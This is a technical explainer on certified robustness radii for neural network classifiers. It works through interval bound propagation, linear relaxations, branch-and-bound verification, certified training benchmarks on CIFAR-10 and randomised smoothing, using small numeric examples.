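# The certified robustness radius of neural networks: definition, computation and the effect of spectral conditioning

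## What does a certified radius promise?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, computes a score for each of several classes and answers with the highest-scoring class. A certified radius is a distance around one particular input, together with a proof that no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the answer. Interest in such proofs began with the discovery that a network that labels a photograph correctly may label it wrongly after a change too slight for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the example of a panda picture that gets a different label after such a change. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example.

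Three families of methods produce certified radii. They use interval bounds on the neurons, random noise on the input, or a limit on how fast the network's output can change. That limit depends on the singular values of the network's weight matrices, which measure how strongly each layer stretches its input. Many researchers have tried to enlarge the radius by controlling those values, but it is not obvious whether this works. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers and perturbations measured by Euclidean length.

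### From attacks to proofs

The study of these perturbations started as a security question. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered a classifier that gives malicious items positive scores and legitimate ones negative scores. Their attacker lowers an item's score as far as possible within a maximum distance of the original, using the gradient to find the direction in which the score falls fastest. They tested the attack on handwritten digits and on detectors of malware in PDF files, and found the detectors easy to evade. They left the choice of distance to the application. For a spam filter, the natural measure might be the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning.

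At about the same time, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that one altered image often fooled several networks with different architectures or training data.

Ordinary testing rarely reveals adversarial perturbations, which are easy to compute but seldom turn up by chance unless they are large (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). A network can therefore cope well with noisy images and still fail on a deliberate change far smaller than the noise. Testing against known attacks is better, but it has also proved unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning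 conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network and none of which came with a proof. Seven had made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other one in part. An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, so a defender has to show that none exists, which failed attacks cannot do however many there are.

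### The robust radius and the certified radius

Write f(x) for the class that the network assigns to the input x, and ‖d‖ for the size of a perturbation d. The **robust radius** at x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the network labels differently:

robust radius at x = the smallest ‖d‖ for which f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

The robust radius is a property of the network, whether or not anyone can compute it. A **certified radius** is a number R with a proof that R is no larger than the robust radius. Zero is always a valid certified radius, but a useless one. A successful attack gives an upper bound instead. If a perturbation of size 0.7 changes the label, the robust radius is at most 0.7. With a certificate for 0.4 as well, we know that the robust radius lies between 0.4 and 0.7.

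A method is *sound* if it never certifies a radius larger than the robust radius. Soundness is essential because an attacker can break the guarantees of an unsound method. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a distance and tries to prove that the label stays constant within that distance. It is *complete* if it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, whereas an incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Most practical methods are incomplete. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier can also be used to find the radius by bisection. If the robust radius lies between 0 and 1, the user tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and after ten calls knows the radius to within about a thousandth.

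Certificates from the random-noise family carry one more qualification. They hold with a high probability that the user chooses in advance, not with certainty.

### A case with an exact answer

A linear classifier's robust radius is simple enough to compute by hand. Linear classifiers are a fair test case because they have adversarial examples too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that people often blamed depth for this flaw.

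Take an input with two coordinates, a and b, and the score

s = 3a + 4b − 5.

The classifier outputs "positive" when the score s is above zero and "negative" otherwise. At the point (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the output is "positive", and an attacker must lower the score by at least 8 to change the output.

The distance an attacker must move the input depends on the norm used to measure it. In the **l2 norm**, which is Euclidean length, the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weight vector (3, 4). A step of length t in that direction lowers the score by 5t, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The robust radius is therefore 8/5 = 1.6, and the nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28). In the **l-infinity norm**, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation of size t can therefore lower both coordinates by t, which lowers the score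 by 3t + 4t = 7t. The robust radius is 8/7, about 1.14, and the nearest boundary point is roughly (1.86, −0.14).

Both numbers are exact for the same classifier at the same point, but they are measured in different norms, so a radius is only meaningful if its norm is stated. A reader who mistook the radius of 1.6 for an l-infinity radius would expect the label to stay the same if both coordinates dropped by 1.6. That drop leads to (1.4, −0.6), where the score is −3.2 and the label has changed.

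*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, by Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, gives the standard conversion, in which an l2 radius of r guarantees an l-infinity radius of r/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. In the example n is 2, so the rule gives 1.6/√2 = 1.13, slightly less than the true 1.14. Images have thousands of coordinates, so dividing by √n makes most l2 certificates too small to be useful as l-infinity certificates.

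### What the usual radii look like in a picture

Much of the work on certified radii uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness is 1/255. Papers therefore write radii as fractions of 255, usually reporting l2 results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and l-infinity results at 8/255.

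An attacker can use an l2 budget on a few values or spread it over many. If the attacker changes k values equally, each can change by up to the budget divided by √k. The table shows this change in brightness steps out of 255.

| Radius | Whole budget on one colour value | Even spread over a patch of 6 × 6 pixels | Even spread over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 in l2 | 36 | 3.5 | 0.65 |
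| 72/255 in l2 | 72 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 108/255 in l2 | 108 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
| 8/255 in l-infinity | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A perturbation of l2 length 36/255, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by less than one step, which is finer than the image format can record. Even at 108/255, the change is a barely perceptible tint over a small patch, or one visibly wrong colour value in one pixel. The l-infinity budget allows every value to change at once by about 3 percent of the brightness range. A perturbation that uses all of it has an l2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest l2 radius in the table.

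Turning one black pixel white has an l2 length of 1.73, almost the same as shifting all 3,072 values by eight steps. In l-infinity, the first change has size 1 and the second 8/255. Neither norm matches human judgement well. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel barely bothers a viewer, but it alters almost every value, and an average change of two steps per value exceeds the l2 budget of 108/255. A certificate in either norm covers small changes to an image's pixel values, but not shifts, rotations or changes of lighting unless these are very small in that norm.

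### A stable answer need not be a correct one

A certified radius guarantees only that the label does not change within that distance, and the proof does not use the correct label. If the true class of the point (3, 1) were "negative", the linear classifier would be wrong there, but its radius would still be 1.6, and every point within that distance would get the same wrong label. Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong model remains confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood, and that no current method certifies correctness, because doing so would require the true answer at the moment of use. Even a classifier that labels every picture a cat has an infinite robust radius at every input.

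Being robust is different from being certifiable. Adversarial training, which fits a network to the worst altered versions of its training images that an attack can find, may produce a network that is hard to fool but has no proof of robustness. A classifier can also be certifiable without being robust. At the point (1, 0.6), the linear classifier has a score of 0.4 and an l2 radius of 0.08, which is exact and easy to compute but covers only very small changes to the input.

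Researchers therefore judge classifiers by **certified accuracy at radius r**, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If a network labels eight of ten test images correctly and five of those eight have certified radii of at least 36/255, its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 50 percent, however large the radii on the two images it got wrong. At radius zero the measure equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as r grows. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything scores 10 percent on CIFAR-10 at every radius, which is a useful baseline for judging published results at large radii, which can be almost as low.

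Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on that share, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. A wide gap between the two could mean that the attack was weak or the proof was loose. Certified accuracy also depends on the test set, because each radius is proven for a single input and must be computed separately for each new input.

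### Lipschitz constants and singular values

In the linear example, the radius was the score divided by 5 or by 7. The **Lipschitz constant** of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs. For the score 3a + 4b − 5, this constant is 5 when the input is measured in l2 and 7 when it is measured in l-infinity. Dividing by the constant matters because a raw score has no fixed scale. Multiplying all three numbers in the formula by ten raises the score at (3, 1) from 8 to 80, but the boundary does not move and the l2 radius is still 1.6. In a network with several classes, the **margin**, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, replaces the score.

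A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so we need the same idea for matrices. Let W be the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long and points in the same direction, and it leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches every other input by a factor between 1 and 3. For example, (1, 0) goes to (2, 1), whose length is √5, about 2.24. The circle of inputs of length 1 becomes an ellipse with semi-axes of length 3 and 1.

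The factors 3 and 1 are the **singular values** of W. The largest, here 3, is the **spectral norm**. It equals the matrix's Lipschitz constant in l2, so two inputs 0.1 apart end up at most 0.3 apart. An attacker who knows W pushes along (1, 1), the direction W stretches most. The **condition number** is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, which is also 3 here. Its best possible value is 1, when the matrix stretches all the directions it does not erase by the same factor.

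The term *spectral conditioning* covers two easily confused operations on singular values. One caps the largest singular value. For instance, dividing every entry of W by 3 lowers the spectral norm to 1, but the singular values become 1 and 1/3, so the condition number is still 3. The other operation makes all singular values nearly equal. Setting both singular values of W to 1 gives the identity matrix, whose condition number is 1. A square matrix whose singular values are all 1 is an **orthogonal matrix**. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that such a matrix preserves the distance between any two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The rescaled W has the same Lipschitz constant, but it shrinks vectors in one direction to a third of their length. Whether this shrinkage reduces the certified radius is one of the main points at issue in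 work on spectral conditioning.

### Why nobody computes the exact radius of a large network

The linear classifier had an exact answer because one formula held for every input. Most networks in this literature use ReLU neurons, which pass a positive value through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is again a linear function, and the problem is much like the one above. But with n ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns to check, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

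Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and finding one would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have none. Their program, Reluplex, postpones deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as it can, and often never has to decide for most of them. They used it to prove several properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, an order of magnitude more than earlier tools could handle but still far fewer than a typical image classifier has.

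The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. For the l-infinity perturbations considered here, which are confined to a box, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) states that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

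The proofs translate logic puzzles into networks, and *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) does so unusually clearly. The puzzle, 3SAT, is a list of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. Soltanalian builds a network with four ReLUs per clause whose inputs, between 0 and 1, stand for the truth values. Each clause adds 1/3 to the output if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, and rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The output can therefore reach m/3 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always tell quickly whether a network's output stays below a threshold would solve every such puzzle quickly.

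Soltanalian proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the worst cases stay hard when small random noise is added to every weight and bias, so their hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Restricting the network to few inputs does not remove the difficulty either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show under another standard assumption that essentially no method is better than enumerating the network's linear pieces one by one, which takes time exponential in the number of inputs. Computing a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard, even with one hidden layer, so the Lipschitz route does not avoid the difficulty.

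These results all concern the worst case. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and Reluplex did succeed on its 45 networks. But the computation that exact methods need grows so quickly with network size that people who need radii for image classifiers do without exact values. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) poses the problem that most of the field has since worked on, which is to find a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation instead of its exact size. A lower bound is still a sound guarantee, but it can be far below the true radius. If a method certifies 0.1 at some image, the robust radius there may be 0.1 or it may be 2. A larger certified radius can therefore come from a network that is harder to fool or from a tighter bound on the same network, and anyone comparing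 radii has to find out which.

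## How do interval bounds and tighter relaxations find a radius?

To certify a radius ε at an input, it is enough to prove that the score keeps its sign at every point within distance ε. Computing the exact range of scores is impractical for a large network, so verifiers compute a wider range that is guaranteed to contain it. When the input's score is positive, the label cannot change if this whole range is above zero. If the range extends below zero, the result is "unknown", because the negative values may come from the extra width and not from any real input.

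Most work of this kind measures perturbations in the l-infinity norm. The inputs within distance ε of an image form a box in which each colour value varies independently, and it is easy to propagate bounds on a box through a network.

### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

A network with two ReLU neurons is small enough to follow each method by hand:

z1 = ReLU(a + b)

z2 = ReLU(a − b)

s = z1 − 0.5 × z2

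As before, the output is "positive" when the score s is above zero. At the input (1, 0) both neurons equal 1 and the score is 0.5.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval and passes the intervals forward, layer by layer. The arithmetic is simplest if each interval has a centre and a half-width, the form that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) use in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. A linear layer with weight matrix W acts on the two separately:

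new centre = W × old centre + bias

new half-width = |W| × old half-width

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The signs don't affect the half-width because each input can move equally far up and down. ReLU never decreases, so its smallest output comes from the lower end of the interval and its largest from the upper end. IBP applies ReLU to both ends and computes the new centre and half-width from the results. For example, the interval from −0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0 to 0.6, with centre 0.3 and half-width 0.3.

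With ε = 0.1 at the input (1, 0), the steps are these:

| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| b | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| a + b | 1 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| a − b | 1 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| z1 and z2, after ReLU | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| s | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The whole interval for s is above zero, so 0.1 is a certified radius. For any ε up to 1/2, the same steps give s an interval with half-width 3ε and lower end 0.5 − 3ε. The lower end is positive for every ε below 1/6, so IBP certifies a radius of 1/6, about 0.167.

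In a network with several classes, IBP bounds the difference between the winning score and each other class's score, and every difference has to stay above zero. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), this takes only as much computation as two forward passes through the network.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

The example has a formula for the lowest score, which can be solved for ε. A large network has no such formula, because a larger ε pushes more of the neurons' intervals across zero, where ReLU changes them. The user can only pick an ε, run the verifier and see whether it finds a proof.

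The bisection that Brau and colleagues describe for complete verifiers also works here if the user treats "unknown" as a failure. For the two-neuron network, IBP fails at 0.5 and 0.25, succeeds at 0.125, fails at 0.1875 and succeeds at 0.156. Further runs converge to 1/6. Each success proves robustness at that radius, so a loose verifier can underestimate the radius but never overestimate it.

Papers that report certified accuracy usually skip the search and run the verifier once on each test image at a fixed ε, such as 8/255. This gives the share of images whose certified radius is at least ε, but not the radius of each image.

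### Why the interval radius is too small

The robust radius of the two-neuron network at (1, 0) is easy to find. For ε below 1/2 both neurons stay active throughout the box, so the score is simply

s = (a + b) − 0.5 × (a − b) = 0.5a + 1.5b.

As with the earlier linear classifier, the robust radius is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 1/4. At (0.75, −0.25) the neurons equal 0.5 and 1, and the score is zero. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from the same classic bound.

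IBP found only two thirds of this radius because its worst case combines the lowest z1 with the highest z2. No input in the box produces both, since z1 is lowest when a is at its minimum and z2 is highest when a is at its maximum. With ε = 1/6, IBP allows z1 = 2/3 together with z2 = 4/3, but the only input that produces this pair is (1, −1/3), which lies outside the box. IBP computes a separate interval for each neuron, and these intervals don't capture that z1 and z2 depend on the same a and b.

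The whole loss comes from a. Increasing a raises both z1 and z2, but the score subtracts half of z2, so the two effects partly cancel and leave a weight of 0.5. IBP adds the effects instead, which gives a weight of 1.5. For b, the two effects on the score have the same sign, so IBP's weight of 1.5 is correct.

In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the intervals can grow until they are useless. Even a 45-degree rotation, which is orthogonal and preserves lengths, widens a box by a factor of √2.

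### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps each neuron's value as a formula in a and b for as long as possible, so that terms can cancel. ReLU is not linear, so linear relaxation bounds it from above and below with two straight lines over the neuron's input range.

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, starts from the score and works backwards. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with one of its two lines, the upper line if the neuron lowers the score and the lower line if it raises the score. This gives a linear expression in the layer before, and CROWN repeats the step until it has a linear expression in the input that never exceeds the true score. The lowest value of that expression over the box follows from the sum of its absolute weights.

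At (1, 0), for ε below 1/2, both neurons have intervals entirely above zero. ReLU is the identity on these intervals, so the substitution gives exactly 0.5a + 1.5b, and CROWN certifies the full robust radius of 1/4.

The same network is harder at the input (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 1. There a − b lies between −2ε and 2ε, so z2 may be active or inactive. Because z2 lowers the score, CROWN needs an upper line, and the best one joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over this interval:

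z2 ≤ 0.5 × (a − b) + ε.

The other neuron stays active for ε below 1/2. Putting both into the score gives

s ≥ (a + b) − 0.25 × (a − b) − 0.5ε = 0.75a + 1.25b − 0.5ε.

The right-hand side is 1 − 0.5ε at the centre of the box. A perturbation can lower it by up to 2ε, so the bound is 1 − 2.5ε and the certified radius is 0.4. IBP uses z1 ≥ 1 − 2ε and z2 ≤ 2ε, which gives a bound of 1 − 3ε and a certified radius of 1/3. The true lowest score is 1 − 2ε. It reaches zero at the origin when ε = 1/2, so the robust radius is 1/2.

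If a neuron with an uncertain sign raises the score, the method uses a lower bounding line. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. CROWN picks the slope by a simple rule. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, which takes longer but gives a tighter bound.

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) uses linear programming duality to derive the same kind of bound. The lowest score of the relaxed network is the optimal value of a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a value no higher than the minimum, so it gives a sound bound even if it is not optimal. Wong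 and Kolter compute one with a single backward pass through a network much like the original.

### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

No choice of lines certifies a radius larger than 0.4 at the input (0.5, 0.5). With ε = 0.4, a − b lies between −0.8 and 0.8. When a − b is −0.8, z2 is 0, and when it is 0.8, z2 is 0.8. Any convex region that contains both of these points also contains the point halfway between them, where a − b is 0 and z2 is 0.4 instead of its true value of 0. At the input (0.1, 0.1), where a − b is also 0, using 0.4 for z2 lowers the score from 0.2 to zero.

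Every method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region has to include that point, however well it solves the resulting problem. Salman and colleagues analysed this limit in 2019 and called it a convex relaxation barrier. A verifier can overcome it by adding inequalities that constrain several neurons jointly, or by splitting the problem.

### Branch and bound

At (0.5, 0.5), the difficulty is not knowing whether z2 is active. If a is at least b, then z2 = a − b and the score is 0.5a + 1.5b. If a is less than b, then z2 = 0 and the score is a + b. Both expressions are at least 1 − 2ε everywhere in the box, so the score is positive for every ε below 1/2. Splitting once on whether z2 is active therefore gives the exact robust radius.

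In large networks, a branch-and-bound verifier first computes a bound by linear relaxation. If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks a neuron whose sign is uncertain, splits the problem into one case for each sign, and bounds each case separately. It repeats this on each branch until the bound there is positive, or stops with a counterexample if it finds an input with the wrong label. In the worst case it must check all 2ⁿ sign patterns of n neurons, so the method is complete only with unlimited time. In practice, the number of splits depends on how tight the bounds are.

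The leading program of this type is α,β-CROWN. The β refers to a method for including the condition behind each split, such as "a is at least b", in the bound. The program also uses cutting planes, additional inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and runs many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP compares such programs on equal-cost hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. Each tool earned ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, and the organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2344.0 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2278.6 and PyRAT with 1813.6. It solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and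 1,182 by counterexample. As in the previous year, the best tools combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

The 45 collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex are still among the benchmarks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per property. Another benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its problems let only one pixel vary. Bugs or rounding errors in a verifier's code can also make it unsound. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample.

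### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Verifiers this strong can still fail on networks that were not trained with verification in mind. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially against perturbations of 2/255. It classified 88.67 percent of the test images correctly, and 72.41 percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

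Certified training makes the bound part of the training objective. For each training image, the program computes a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and each other score, then applies the usual loss function to these bounds instead of the actual differences. If the bounds are sound, the result is at least as large as the loss under the worst possible attack. Raghunathan and colleagues point out an advantage over adversarial training, which minimises a lower bound on that loss. Minimising a lower bound can lead to a network for which the bound is loose, because the loss looks small where the attack merely failed. Looseness in an upper bound makes the loss look larger, so minimising it tends to lead away from networks for which the bound is loose.

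To get their own certificate, they applied a semidefinite relaxation, a different convex problem, to networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network had a test error of 4.2 percent, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35 percent.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that plain IBP could train much larger networks and beat more sophisticated methods. Training directly on the full ε is unstable, so they started with a very small ε and the ordinary loss, then gradually increased both ε and the weight of the interval loss. The 2019 paper on stabilising IBP reports that training is sensitive to this schedule and that finding a good one for a new data set takes a lot of experimentation.

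### Why does the loosest bound train so well?

Melis and colleagues report that training on linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training on IBP, even though the relaxations give tighter bounds. They cite two explanations from earlier work.

Jovanović and colleagues' explanation is that tighter relaxations make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. For example, CROWN gives the lower line slope 1 if the neuron's interval reaches further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights can flip the slope, and the bound may then jump. By contrast, the ends of an IBP interval move continuously with the weights.

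Mao and colleagues find that IBP training produces networks on which IBP is fairly tight, and that training on other bounds does not. Gowal and colleagues had already observed that the IBP bound can be quite weak for networks in general, but that a network can adapt during training until the bound is tight.

A small change to the two-neuron network shows what such an adaptation might look like. If we replace the second neuron with z2 = ReLU(2 − a − b) and keep everything else, both neurons still equal 1 at (1, 0), the score is still 0.5, and IBP still certifies 1/6. But increasing a now raises z1 and lowers z2, and both changes raise the score. Nothing cancels, so IBP is exact. The score near this input is 1.5a + 1.5b − 1, so the robust radius is also 1/6, down from 1/4 in the original network. A tight bound does not by itself make a network robust, so IBP training has to raise the scores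 as well. It also penalises every cancellation, which restricts the available networks and is a plausible reason why networks trained on IBP alone have low ordinary accuracy.

The advantage of the looser bound can depend on the perturbation size. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final scores. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings of both CROWN-IBP and IBP on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94 percent at 2/255, against 55.99 percent for IBP. At 8/255, IBP did better, with 35.35 percent against 34.41 percent. The best CROWN-IBP settings kept some of the CROWN bound until the end of training at 2/255, but moved almost entirely to IBP at 8/255.

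The strongest recent methods use IBP more sparingly. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first looks for an adversarial example and then applies IBP to a small box around it instead of to the whole region. In the two-neuron example, IBP's bound is off by exactly ε, so a box a tenth of the size has a tenth of the error. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial loss with a term that trains the network to match the scores of an adversarially trained one. The weight on IBP can be tiny. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on one data set. As they lowered the weight, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

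These training losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove robustness. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. Tight bounds that take more computation are therefore now used to verify trained networks, while training uses a small amount of the bound that takes the least.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

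Published accuracies are hard to compare because research groups tune their methods with unequal care. Mao and colleagues therefore built the benchmark CTBench (2025), which runs the methods in one code library and searches systematically for good settings. Kaulen and colleagues searched over the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy, with 300 training runs per method. The table combines these results with figures from Melis and colleagues and from networks that Ladner and colleagues describe in the competition report. CC-Dist is the method of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which also learns from an adversarially trained network. All figures are percentages of the test images, for l-infinity perturbations.

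| Network | Ordinary accuracy, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
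| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| MTL-IBP, competition network | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly better than IBP alone, by about ten points of certified accuracy and more than ten of ordinary accuracy. The competition network has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in the table, at 66.04 percent. At 8/255 the ReLU networks all lie between 35.27 and 35.84 percent. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about half a point, so the ranking at this radius means very little. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. The differences between methods were modest throughout their search. At 8/255, the older IBP and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high ordinary accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better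 when certified accuracy was the priority.

A better verifier could raise certified accuracy somewhat at 2/255 but very little at 8/255. AD-CERT's network for 8/255 withstands AutoAttack on 36.69 percent of the images and is certified on 35.84 percent, so a better verifier could add at most 0.85 points. At 2/255 the two figures are 68.39 and 65.08 percent, a gap of 3.31 points. For the competition network at 2/255, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 6.58 percent of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04 to 72.62 percent. A wider version has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28 percent, but the verifier timed out on 14.33 percent of the images, so the wider network may well be the more robust of the two.

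Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the tuned MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison between networks unchanged, so they recommend shorter limits.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that much of this literature is biased because researchers commonly choose training settings by accuracy on the test images. They did the same in their main results to keep them comparable. When they instead set aside a fifth of the training images for choosing settings, every method did worse at 2/255. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but the published figures are probably somewhat too high for new images of the same kind.

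SortNet's 40.39 percent at 8/255 is four and a half points above the best ReLU network in the table. SortNet's design limits how fast its output can change with l-infinity distance, so the radius follows directly from the margin, without interval bounds or branch and bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison of recent progress because Lipschitz-based methods have been the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

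## How does randomised smoothing find a radius?

Interval bounds and branch and bound work through a network neuron by neuron, so they need more computation for larger networks. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's predictions. It builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote of these predictions over many noisy copies of the input, and certifies that classifier instead of the original. Lécuyer and colleagues derived certificates of this kind in 2019 from differential privacy, a theory of how much small changes to the input of a randomised computation can affect its output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the best possible l2 radius for normally distributed noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), and most later work uses their theorem and procedure.

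### The theorem

Let f be the base classifier, the original network. Add to every coordinate of the input x an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

Let pA be the probability of the winning class at x and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at every point closer to x, in l2 distance, than

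R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − pA. Putting this value in place of pB gives a simpler radius that is never too large:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), for pA above 1/2.

With pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If we also knew that the runner-up class had probability 0.05, the full formula would give 0.73.

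The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, which can have any architecture and any number of parameters. But the radius applies only to the smoothed classifier g, and f may still have adversarial examples very close to x.

### Why the radius holds

The probability pA is the share of the noise cloud around x that lands in the region of inputs that f assigns to the winning class. An attacker who moves x by a distance t moves the whole cloud by t, while the region stays where it is. We don't know the region's shape, so we look for the region with share pA whose share falls most when the cloud moves.

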